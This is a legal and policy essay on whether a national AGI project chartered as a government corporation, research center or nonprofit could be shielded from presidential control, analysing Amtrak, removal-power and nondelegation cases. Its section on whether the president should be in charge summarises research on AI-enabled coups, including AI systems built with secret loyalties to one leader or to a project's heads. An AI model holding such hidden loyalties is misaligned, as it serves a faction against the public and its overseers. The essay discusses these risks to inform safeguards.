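# Can a Government Corporation, Research Center or Chartered Nonprofit Shield a National AGI Project from the President?

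## What an insulating charter must prevent, and the forms available

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the effort to build it. A national AGI project would be a single government-backed effort, whatever its legal form. Those drafting a law for it would have to decide how much of the project the president may direct. They would set those limits mainly in the charter, the statute or founding document that establishes an entity's purposes, powers, board and funding.

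Legal form matters because a president has much more control over some kinds of organization than others. A president can give orders to a cabinet department and dismiss its head the same day, but can't do either to a university or a charity. Congress has used several forms between these extremes for passenger trains, weapons laboratories and legal aid. An insulating charter is meant to use one of these forms to give an AGI project insulation, meaning legal protection of its decisions from presidential direction.

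Washington is meanwhile weighing part-ownership of existing AI companies. The American Action Forum's *AI*, a critical commentary from a policy institute that favors free markets, describes two schemes. Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would give the government half of each company, with voting shares and board seats. President Donald Trump has preferred deals. His administration took equity in more than a dozen companies, beginning with a "golden share" (a share with special rights of control) in U.S. Steel, and then opened talks with OpenAI about a government stake. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which it might seed with its own shares.

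That plan would need an act of Congress to create the fund and name the agency that holds the shares. The American Action Forum mentions Commerce and Treasury as candidates. The president can dismiss the head of either department at any time, so the president would in effect vote the shares unless Congress wrote some other rule.

The other recent step, a White House accord on "super intelligence", is much weaker in law. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, gives the president no new legal power over the companies, and does not limit the powers a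 president already has.

### What the proposals say about the president

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, officially called for a national AGI project on 19 November 2024 in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation, in the *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission said Congress should give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and should direct the secretary of defense to assign AI supplies a "DX" rating, which would give them top national priority.

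The Commission's recommendation does not specify a legal form, a board or any limit on the president. A statute that copied its text would leave the president in full control, because the money and contracting authority would go to executive branch officials whom the president appoints and can dismiss.

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit policy group, asks for direct presidential control. Its 2025 memo to the president, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calls for several parallel AGI programs "accountable to the President". A steering committee modeled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940 would report directly to him for six months. The president's "AI Czar" would oversee a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, and a general would run it. The memo's reasons are speed and coordination against China. It does not address what should happen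 if the president misuses the result.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gives the fullest plan for the internal governance of a government project in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but proposes ways to make a centralized project safer. One is a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding powers granted by Congress in statute. The technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before each large training run and before the project used a new model internally or gave it wider access to data and systems. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

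On paper, Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would let the president alone order an immediate halt to training, but not order it to start or resume, because that would require a safety case and the board's consent.

The board's weak point is its membership. Hastings-Woodhouse models appointments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. For the Safety Board, the president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. She proposes no rule on dismissing members. If the president can dismiss them at will, he may remove members who refuse one training run before they can refuse another. The party limit would do little to prevent this, since a president can find loyal nominees outside his own party.

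There is a second gap, and I think it is the more serious for anyone worried about abuse of power.

The board would judge only technical safety. Decisions about what to use the AI for would stay with what Hastings-Woodhouse calls the wider policy establishment, which in practice means mostly the executive branch. She puts the concentration of power beyond the scope of her report, but she asks the project to plan for an internal coup and suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention as the response. Military intervention fails if the president, who commands the military, is behind the coup.

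*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research group Forethought, addresses the danger by giving other countries a say in major decisions. Its author expects to be wrong on many specifics. Nine founding countries would set up a treaty organization and contract the development out to one or more companies. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, enough to carry any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. They include the choice of company, the release of a model, and the limits on the principles that govern the AI's behavior. One such limit should keep the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

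A purely national charter could borrow that last rule. The voting system is harder to borrow because it restrains the United States as a whole, and Forethought does not say who in Washington would cast the American vote. Under the nearest precedent, the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, American representatives at the United Nations vote as the president instructs. A president with the same authority here would decide every routine matter and could veto every major one, since the other members together hold at most 48 percent of the votes.

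The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would rather the government not own the project. One or more ordinary corporations would develop AGI, and investors worldwide, including foreign governments, could buy shares. To deter Washington from seizing it, the company could place data centers and intellectual property abroad. It could also give cryptographic keys to a group of countries, so that its American data centers would stop working unless enough of those countries kept sending approval. Officials would pledge not to nationalize the company, ideally in laws and treaties.

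These devices protect property but do much less to limit government direction, because Bostrom leaves the host government free to block products and even to stop the development of more advanced models until they meet its standards. He also expects that a very fast advance in AI would require unusually close ties between company and government, perhaps with regular meetings that include the president. He calls the result a kind of dual veto, in which company and government each hold significant power.

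None of these proposals places AGI development in a government corporation, a federally funded research center or a chartered nonprofit. Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest by proposing that one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories house a side project on verifying international AI agreements. Anyone drafting a charter for one of the three forms has to work out the details almost from scratch.

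### Whether the president should be in charge

The case for insulation starts from the risk that a leader could use AGI to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do the same work would remove that check. A leader could deploy systems loyal to him alone, or keep the most capable systems for a small circle. Bostrom has a similar worry about a nationalized project, and points to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew that it existed, and Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

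The case against insulation is an old constitutional argument. Alexander Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 70 that a single executive makes it easier for the public to see whom to blame. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court reasoned similarly that a president who cannot oversee officials cannot answer to voters for what they do. On this view, AGI is too powerful a technology to hand to an unelected board. Insulation also moves power rather than reducing it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves include the heads of AI projects among the people who might stage a coup, for instance by building secret loyalties into their systems.

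How far a charter should shield the project from the president depends largely on whether voters, Congress and the courts could still restrain a president who had AGI. The accountability argument works well for decisions that the public can see and punish at the next election, but badly for a secret project whose products might weaken that election. This objection supports only limited insulation, which would stop a president from obtaining systems loyal to one person, reserving the best systems for a few allies, or overriding a halt ordered by the project's safety body. A charter could do this and still leave the president in charge of diplomacy and able to stop the project.

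### How a president controls an entity

A charter that blocks one route to control may leave the others open. There are five to check.

- Appointment. A president who picks the board or the director can choose people who already agree with him. Fixed, staggered terms slow this down, but seats fall vacant during every presidency.
- Dismissal. This gives force to everything else, since an official who can lose the job tomorrow may comply with a hint.
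- Orders. Executive orders and presidential memoranda direct federal agencies and officers. A private company can ignore them unless a statute or a contract makes them binding on it.
- Contracts and money. An agency can attach conditions to a contract, decline to renew it or hold back funds. A project that needs federal money to run its data centers is very exposed here, however independent its board. Government shares add votes to this kind of influence.
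- General statutory powers. Some laws apply to private companies whatever their charters say. The Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders first, is one, and export controls are another. Bostrom notes that the government exerts a great deal of control over defense contractors in which it typically owns no stake, partly through security clearances and partly because it is their main customer.

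The proposals cover this list unevenly. Hastings-Woodhouse deals with orders in detail but leaves dismissal open, while Bostrom deals with seizure and leaves regulation with the government. Even if no president could remove its board, a project could still lose its computing power to a government order.

### The legal terms

Article II of the Constitution gives the president the executive power, which is the power to carry out federal law. Deciding which companies may train large AI models, and punishing those that train them without permission, would be a use of that power. Running experiments on one's own computers is much less obviously a use of that power, since companies and universities do it every day without authority from the government.

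People who exercise significant authority under federal law, in a continuing government position, are officers of the United States. The president nominates principal officers, the Senate confirms them, and they answer only to the president. Inferior officers have a supervisor below the president, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. In a government-run AGI project, board members with final authority over training runs would probably be principal officers. A laboratory director whose decisions the board could reverse would more likely be an inferior officer.

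At-will removal means dismissal for any reason or none. For-cause protection allows dismissal only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026, bears directly on when Congress may grant this protection. Protection is layered when both an official and that official's superior have for-cause protection, which puts the president two steps away from the person who makes the decision.

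### The three forms

A government corporation is a corporation that Congress creates for a public purpose and that the United States wholly or partly owns. One example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates electricity. Government corporations can own assets and earn revenue, so they can depend less on yearly appropriations than departments do.

A university, nonprofit or company runs a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) as a contractor, under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, its sponsor. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Manhattan Project designed the atomic bomb, is now an FFRDC sponsored by the Department of Energy. The contractor employs the scientists, but the money and oversight come from an agency whose head serves under the president.

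A chartered nonprofit is a nonprofit corporation that Congress creates or authorizes and declares by statute not to be a federal agency. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for people with low incomes, is one, and the president nominates its board. If such a corporation is private, the private nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving it governmental power unless a public official supervises it. The statutory declaration also does not bind a court deciding whether the corporation is part of the government under the Constitution.

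## Deciding whether the entity is part of the government

The Supreme Court has twice considered the legal effect of a statute declaring that an entity is not part of the government. Both cases concerned Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, which Congress created in 1970 to take over passenger trains from private companies. The statute said that Amtrak "will not be an agency or establishment of the United States Government". Someone drafting a charter for an AGI project will probably want to copy that sentence, which has some legal effect but cannot put the project outside the Constitution.

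### A billboard in Penn Station

Michael Lebron, who makes billboard displays about public issues, contracted to lease a large sign in New York's Pennsylvania Station for January and February 1993. According to legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp*, Lebron planned to fill it with a photomontage criticizing the conservative politics of the Coors beer company. Amtrak refused the display because it was political, and Lebron sued, claiming that this violated his right to free speech.

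Because the First Amendment restrains only the government, a private landlord may turn down a political advertisement. Lebron therefore had a case only if Amtrak's refusal to display his advertisement counted as an act of the government. The trial court ruled that it did, because federal involvement in Amtrak was so pervasive. The Second Circuit disagreed in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1993), partly because Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government body.

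Lebron won in the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), by eight votes to one. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes when it meets three conditions:

1. The government created it by special law.
2. The government did so to further governmental objectives.
3. The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

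Amtrak met all three conditions. Congress created it by special statute, set detailed goals for it in the interest of "the public convenience and necessity", and let the president appoint most of its board.

The justices still gave the disclaimer legal effect. It settles matters that Congress controls, such as whether the Administrative Procedure Act (the general statute on how agencies make rules and decisions) applies to the corporation. It can also remove privileges that Congress is free to take away, including the government's immunity from lawsuits. The same disclaimer in an AGI project's charter could therefore exempt the project from many statutory procedures and expose it to lawsuits. But Congress cannot use the disclaimer to decide what constitutional rights people have against the corporation, because the government could then escape its constitutional duties by creating a corporation.

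Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, objecting that Lebron had expressly disavowed this argument in the lower courts. Her objection now has little practical importance, since eight justices relied on the 1995 ruling twenty years later.

### Where federal control was temporary or partial

Scalia had to explain why Amtrak differed from Conrail, a railroad Congress set up in the 1970s to take over bankrupt lines in the Northeast. The president could appoint, directly or indirectly, eight of Conrail's fifteen directors, but the Supreme Court had held in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974) that Conrail was not part of the government. The federal seats protected the United States as guarantor of Conrail's debts, and voting control would pass to the shareholders once federal obligations fell below half of those debts.

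Other directors represented the owners of Conrail's securities. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 45—Railroads*, a special court appointed trustees for each class of deposited securities, and the trustees picked directors on the holders' behalf. In a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 45* (1994), Congress later arranged to sell the government's shares to the public. The government controlled Amtrak, by contrast, "not as a creditor but as a policymaker", and no event would end that control.

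Comsat, the Communications Satellite Corporation, fails the majority condition more plainly. Congress created it in 1962 as a publicly traded company to develop a commercial satellite system, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Chemerinsky nevertheless lists both Comsat and the Legal Services Corporation among the corporations that the *Lebron* ruling makes part of the government. His reading is well supported for Legal Services, whose board the president nominates, but for Comsat it is hard to reconcile with a test that requires power over a majority of the seats.

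A charter modeled on Conrail could leave an AGI project legally private but still under the president's control. Suppose the Treasury guarantees loans for the project's data centers and the president names most of the directors until the project repays the debt. Under the reasoning about Conrail, the project might count as private. If the debt took ten years to repay and AGI arrived in five, the president would control the board throughout the critical period, and people the project mistreated might have no constitutional claim against it.

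Senator Sanders's equity plan would not obviously turn OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI into government bodies under the three-part test, even with federal directors on their boards, because Congress did not create these companies by special law.

### The train standards case

The second Amtrak case was about power over other companies. Amtrak runs mostly on tracks that freight railroads own, and since 1973 its trains have had legal preference on them. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, to write performance standards jointly. The 2010 standards required trains to be on time at least 80 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the route and year. They also limited delays for which the track's owner was responsible to 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles.

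If an Amtrak train's on-time average fell below 80 percent for two consecutive quarters, the Surface Transportation Board, the federal rail regulator, could investigate and award damages against a freight railroad that had failed to give Amtrak preference.

The freight railroads' trade association sued. It argued that Congress had let a private company help write the rules for its own industry. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in 2013 and treated the statutory label as decisive. In the Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the justices threw out that ruling and held that Amtrak was governmental when it issued the standards. Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion relied on these facts:

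- Ownership. The secretary of transportation held all of Amtrak's preferred stock and most of its common stock.
- Board. It had nine members: the secretary, seven people whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, and Amtrak's own president, whom the other eight chose. Congress capped their pay. The executive branch had concluded in 2003 that the president could remove the appointed members without cause.
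- Goals. Amtrak had to pursue aims beyond profit, such as reduced fares for disabled and elderly passengers and mobility during national disasters.
- Supervision. Amtrak reported every year to Congress and the president, had an inspector general and answered requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Congress even required a route between Louisiana and Florida, and American materials for purchases above $1 million.
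- Subsidy. Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in its first 43 years, and recently over $1 billion a year.

The Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Constitution* (2017) observes that the Court did not explain how much each of these factors counts and gave little guidance for bodies other than Amtrak. A drafter can apply the *Lebron* test by counting the board seats the government fills, but the 2015 approach also requires guessing how a judge will weigh the budget and the reporting duties.

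In 2016 Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote a Tenth Circuit decision holding that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was a governmental entity. The Congressional Research Service reports that the court weighed law enforcement's part in the center's daily work, its government funding and the "sizable" presence of officials on its board. A national AGI project could look similar even with few presidential appointees, especially if it depended on federal money and had intelligence officers working in its offices.

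Protecting directors from dismissal might slightly weaken the case for governmental status, since Kennedy counted the president's power to remove Amtrak's directors as one sign of government control. It would not affect the three-part test in *Lebron*, which includes the power to appoint directors but not the power to remove them.

### Oaths and appointments

Justice Samuel Alito joined Kennedy's opinion and wrote separately about its consequences. He reasoned that if Amtrak is part of the government, the people who run it must meet the Constitution's requirements for officers. They must swear an oath to support the Constitution and receive a commission from the president. The railroads had told the Court that Amtrak's directors did not take this oath, and the government had not responded.

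Alito saw a bigger problem with how Amtrak's president was appointed. In his view, every member of a board that heads an agency must be a principal officer, because each can cast the deciding vote. But the other directors chose Amtrak's president, without a presidential nomination. The government replied that he was only an inferior officer because those directors could dismiss him. Alito doubted this, because if Amtrak's president broke a tie, the directors he had sided with would be unlikely to seek his removal.

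Even if he were an inferior officer, the board could appoint him only if Amtrak was a department. Alito was not sure it was one, because the secretary of transportation sat on its board and the Surface Transportation Board could name an arbitrator with power over Amtrak.

No other justice joined this opinion, so it binds no court. Future challengers can still use its arguments, but an AGI charter can easily address some of them. Directors can take the oath and receive commissions, and the chief executive can attend board meetings without a vote. The appointment problem is harder to fix, because a director chosen by a university or scientific academy does not become a properly appointed officer by taking an oath.

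Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but objected to asking how much control the government has over Amtrak. He would ask first what kind of power the entity exercises. In his view, making general rules for private conduct is legislative power, which Congress must exercise itself, and executive power must stay with people the president controls. If more justices adopted this view, an AGI board's functions would matter more than the number of its presidential appointees.

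### The rulings after the case went back

The Supreme Court sent the remaining questions back to the D.C. Circuit, which struck down the standards scheme again in 2016, this time treating Amtrak as governmental. The court's first ground was that the scheme violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because Congress had given Amtrak power to regulate the freight railroads even though Amtrak had its own economic interest and competed with them for use of the tracks.

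The same objection would apply to a national AGI project, even a government-owned one, that competed with private laboratories for chips and electricity while also deciding how much of either they could have. The 2016 panel required both self-interest and regulatory power before finding a violation, so a charter can avoid the problem by not giving the project that regulatory power.

The panel's second ground was the arbitrator's appointment. If Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration failed to agree on standards within 180 days, either could ask the Surface Transportation Board to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision nobody could review. The judges concluded that an official with such final authority was a principal officer, so the Board could not make the appointment. They did not decide whether Amtrak's president held office lawfully.

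*Association of American Railroads v. Department of Transportation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, criticizes the reasoning. It argues that many mid-level officials make final decisions, so a test based on finality alone would expose thousands of appointments to challenge. It also cites an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit cured a similar defect in the appointment of the judges who set copyright royalties by striking the limits on their removal. An AGI safety official with unreviewable power to halt training could face a similar challenge, so the charter may have to require Senate confirmation or let a superior dismiss the official at will.

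The case returned to the D.C. Circuit over the remedy in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018). Judge Patricia Millett's opinion severed the unconstitutional arbitration clause, which means it struck that clause and left the rest of the statute in force. Amtrak could still propose standards and argue for them, but none could take effect without the approval of the Federal Railroad Administration, a neutral agency. Judge David Tatel dissented, reading the 2016 decision as barring Amtrak from any part in the regulatory process.

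For someone drafting a charter to shield a project from the president, how a court remedies a violation matters as much as whether it finds one. Congress had included the arbitrator to break deadlocks between Amtrak and an agency inside a cabinet department. Once the arbitration provision was severed, the agency had the final say. If a court severed the clause that lets an independent panel overrule an AGI project's sponsoring department, the project would survive, but the final say would go to the department, whose head the president can dismiss.

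### What governmental and private status each bring

If the project is part of the government, it must obey the Bill of Rights. It could not cut off a customer's access to its AI in retaliation for political views, or take property without compensation. It would also be bound by the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In the missing children case, Gorsuch's court considered whether the center violated that amendment when it searched a man's email without a warrant. An AGI project that read users' conversations and passed them to the police would be open to the same challenge.

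These duties give some protection against a president who misuses the project. They help only people who discover what happened to them and can challenge it in court, which is unlikely if the project is secret. Governmental status also has a drawback, because it exposes the entity to the president's authority under Article II.

The constitutional doctrine on removing officers does not apply to a private project, because its directors are not officers. Congress may therefore protect them from removal much as state law protects the directors of an ordinary company. The private nondelegation doctrine restricts the project instead.

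The doctrine's leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 law let a majority of the coal producers and miners in a region set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest. The Supreme Court struck it down, objecting that private people with interests of their own were regulating their unwilling competitors.

The Supreme Court soon allowed private businesses a role in regulation when officials kept control. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the secretary of agriculture wrote tobacco standards that took effect only if two-thirds of the growers in a market agreed. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), coal producers proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Millett used both cases in 2018 to explain why Amtrak could help make rules as long as a neutral agency could refuse its proposals.

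The newest ruling, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (27 June 2025), concerns a fund that subsidizes telecommunications service for schools, libraries, hospitals, rural areas and people with low incomes. Telecommunications carriers must pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) appointed a private company to administer it. According to the law firm Venable (2025), the company calculates each carrier's contribution rate by a formula in the FCC's rules, and the FCC can review and revise the calculation before it takes effect.

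Opponents claimed that Congress had given too much power to the FCC, or that the FCC had given too much to the company. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a six-to-three majority, rejected both claims. According to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers’ Research*, the majority held that the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for nonbinding advice.

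A private AGI project that followed this model could test other companies' systems, propose safety standards and calculate fees, but it could not bind those companies on its own. An agency would have to be free to reject or rewrite its conclusions. If that agency is a cabinet department such as Commerce, the supervision that makes the arrangement lawful also gives the president a way to control the project.

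A private project can still run its own laboratory. Congress can leave decisions about training and releasing the project's own models to a private board without delegating governmental authority.

### Why *Lebron* does not settle who can dismiss a director

Lebron sued Amtrak for refusing to display his artwork, and the justices held that Amtrak is part of the government for the purpose of individual rights against the government. No one in the case had tried to fire an Amtrak director, and the justices did not consider whether the directors were officers of the United States, whether they exercised executive power or whether Congress could protect them from dismissal.

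Whether an entity is part of the government, whether its personnel are officers, and whether limits on their removal are valid are separate questions. A government corporation can employ ticket agents and mechanics who are plainly not officers. Whether its directors are officers depends on the authority they exercise. If they are, a court must still decide whether any limit on their removal is valid. In 2025, litigants were still disputing whether the U.S. Institute of Peace exercised executive power, even though Congress had created it and the president appointed its board.

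Ten years after the billboard ruling, it was still unclear whether Amtrak's directors were officers of the United States. The president had appointed two of them without Senate confirmation while the Senate was in recess, a power that covers only such officers. In a 2005 memo for its *Hearing on Current Governance Issues at Amtrak*, the House Subcommittee on Railroads said that arguably neither man held a valid seat, which would have put the board's quorum, and so its transactions, in doubt.

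The 2015 ruling extended the analysis from individual rights to the separation of powers, but only for Amtrak's joint issuance of the train standards. Kennedy noted the executive branch's view that the president could dismiss Amtrak's directors, but he didn't need to rule on it because no director had sued. In *Free Enterprise Fund*, which concerned the accounting oversight board, the parties agreed that the board was part of the government, so the case did not test that question.

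Private status leaves a smaller gap in the entity's protection from the president. The *Harvard Law Review* comment cites the usual rule that the power to appoint someone includes the power to remove them. If the charter doesn't address removal, a president might claim the power to dismiss his own appointees from a private board. The charter should state their terms and name who, if anyone, can remove them.

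### Three boards of nine

Suppose Congress charters an AGI project by special law and gives it public goals. Its board has nine permanent seats, and six directors must approve each large training run, which is one way to set the supermajority that Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. In three versions of the project, the president appoints nine, five or four of the directors, and private institutions choose any others.

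| | Nine presidential appointees | Five | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority condition in *Lebron* | Met | Met by one seat | Not met |
| Likely constitutional status | Governmental | Governmental | Uncertain |
| What the appointees can do if they vote together | Approve or block a training run | Block a run, but need one more vote to approve it | Block a run, but need two more votes to approve it |
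| Main legal weakness | No seat independent of the president | Four directors whom the president did not appoint | Any binding power over outsiders |

The board of nine appointees is the easiest to defend in court. If they are officers, the president has nominated all of them and the Senate can confirm them, which answers Alito's objection to how Amtrak's president was appointed. The drawback is political, because the seats alone do not insulate the project from the president. Any insulation depends on the directors' terms and on whether Congress can validly limit their dismissal.

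With five appointees, the president's side can no longer approve a training run alone, but the project remains governmental. The test is the power to appoint a majority, and five of nine is a majority whatever the voting rule. If the board licenses private laboratories or otherwise binds outsiders, Alito's reasoning would require the president to appoint the other four directors as well. A company could then ask a court to set aside a licensing decision because four people without valid appointments took part. The objection is much weaker if the board only manages the project's own research, since its members may then lack the authority that makes someone an officer.

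Reducing the number to four takes the project outside the literal terms of the *Lebron* test, but the drafter must count every federal seat. If the secretary of defense held one of the remaining five by virtue of office, the government would control a majority, much as the transportation secretary's seat added to federal control of Amtrak. If the speaker of the House filled a seat, it would probably count too, because the test refers to the government's power of appointment and not just the president's. Giving the four appointees a role in choosing their colleagues would be risky for the same reason.

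An entity with the four-seat board could still be ruled part of the government under the 2015 approach. Amtrak-sized subsidies, detailed instructions from Congress and officials working inside the project would all count against private status. The case for private status would be strongest if universities or the outgoing directors chose the other five members and the project had substantial money of its own from customers, donors or an endowment. Congress would then have to accept less supervision of the project, which strengthens the objection that insulation weakens accountability.

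Misjudging whether a court would treat the four-seat board as governmental would do the most harm if the project also regulated others. If the court held that the board was governmental, it could find that five directors had not been properly appointed. If it held that the board was private, it could strike down any binding rules that no agency had the power to reject. An outside company would have little to challenge under either ruling if the charter limited the board to overseeing the project's own research.

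## Protecting the leaders from dismissal

If a court finds that the AGI project belongs to the government and that its directors are officers exercising executive power, Congress can now do very little to stop the president from dismissing them. Congress could do much more before June 2026, and most of the boards a drafter might copy were created then. They include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for appointments in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, whose members' for-cause protection probably no longer holds.

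### From a postmaster to an independent counsel

The Constitution has rules for appointing officers but, apart from impeachment, none for dismissing them. The Supreme Court addressed this gap in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The Court held that requirement invalid. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that a president cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be free to remove subordinates he can no longer be responsible for.

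Nine years later the Court retreated, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). By law, the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt dismissed one of them, William Humphrey, without giving such a cause, and the justices ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. They described the commission's work as partly legislative and partly judicial, and therefore outside the executive power. Congress went on to create dozens of boards whose members the president could not dismiss at will.

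In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court voted seven to one to uphold a rule that the attorney general could dismiss an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials, only for good cause. Chief Justice William Rehnquist asked whether this protection kept the president from doing his constitutional job and concluded that it did not, partly because the counsel was an inferior officer with a narrow assignment.

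### The accounting board

The closest precedent for a chartered AGI body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after a series of corporate accounting scandals. Congress set it up as a nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not an agency of the United States, in nearly the same words it had used for Amtrak. The board's staff were not federal employees, so it could pay them far more than the government scale allows. That would make this form attractive for an AGI project that had to compete with private laboratories for researchers.

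The board regulated every accounting firm that audited American public companies. It wrote auditing standards and inspected the firms, and it could fine them or bar them from these audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appointed the board's five members and could dismiss them only for good cause, narrowly defined. Everyone in the case assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause, although no statute contains that rule.

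A small Nevada accounting firm sued after the board criticized its audits and began to investigate it. The nonprofit form and the disclaimer did not help the board, because both sides accepted that it was part of the government and that its members were officers. The Supreme Court held the layered protection unconstitutional by five votes to four in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010).

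Suppose the president concludes that a board member is neglecting her work. He cannot dismiss her, because only the SEC can. If the commissioners decide that her conduct does not amount to good cause, he cannot dismiss them for that decision, because disagreeing with the president is not neglect of duty. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that this leaves the decision with people who do not answer to the president. With a single layer of protection, the president or someone he could freely dismiss would make it.

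The board's defenders pointed out that the SEC approved the board's rules and could overturn its penalties. Roberts answered that power over a body's work is not the same as power over the people who do it, and that the board could start inspections and investigations on its own. Roberts's reasoning would also apply to an AGI charter that put a protected safety panel under a protected commission, even if the commission reviewed all of the panel's decisions.

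The justices struck down only the limit on dismissing board members, so the SEC could dismiss them at will. They left in place the protection from dismissal that SEC commissioners were assumed to have. The Act had no severability clause telling courts to keep the rest of the statute if one part was struck down, but Roberts found the Act "fully operative as a law" without the limit, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court 'Reinvigorates' Separation of Powers with Ruling on SOX Board Removals*. The board continued to regulate accountants after the ruling.

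Ballotpedia's *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* notes that the Court also held that the SEC's commissioners together count as the head of a department, so they could appoint the accounting board's members as inferior officers. The board of a freestanding AGI agency could probably appoint its chief executive in the same way. Justice Alito's doubts about Amtrak arose partly because officials from elsewhere in the government helped run it, so a drafter who wants to rely on the SEC precedent should keep other agencies' officials off the board.

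### Agencies with a single director

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, created after the 2008 financial crisis, had one director instead of a commission. The president could dismiss the director only for the same three causes that applied to FTC commissioners. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Court struck down that protection. Roberts wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* had concerned a group of experts, and he refused to extend it to one person running an agency alone. He suggested that Congress could solve the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember agency. Six years later, that structure would no longer have protected the leaders of an AGI project.

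In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that an agency with a narrow job can protect its director from dismissal because it poses less of a threat to the president's authority, so the designer of a small AGI body cannot rely on it. Defenders of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had made that argument. Like the agency in *Seila Law*, it had a single director whom the president could dismiss only for cause. *Despite constitutional violation court rejects broad relief for shareholders of mortgage giants* (Howe, 2021) reports that Justice Alito called *Seila Law* "all but dispositive". *Supreme Court Holds FHFA's Structure Is Unconstitutional*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that seven justices joined this part of the ruling and quotes Alito's explanation that "the nature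 and breadth of an agency's authority is not dispositive".

If a director heads an agency and has executive duties, the president must be able to dismiss him at will, even if he has a small staff and few duties. Shrinking an AGI regulator until it supervises only two or three laboratories would therefore not protect its director from dismissal.

The shareholders who brought *Collins* won on the constitutional point but failed to undo an arrangement that sent the mortgage companies' earnings to the Treasury. Nielson (2021), in *Three Views of the Administrative State*, explains that an invalid limit on removal does not by itself invalidate an agency's past actions. Anyone seeking to undo those actions must show that the limit caused harm. The Court distinguished a director with invalid protection from removal from one whose appointment was unlawful. An AGI project's approval of a training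 run would therefore probably stand if its directors were wrongly protected, but would be much easier to attack if they were wrongly appointed.

### The Federal Trade Commission ruling

In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and accused neither of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. The Supreme Court put that judgment on hold while it considered the case, then ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

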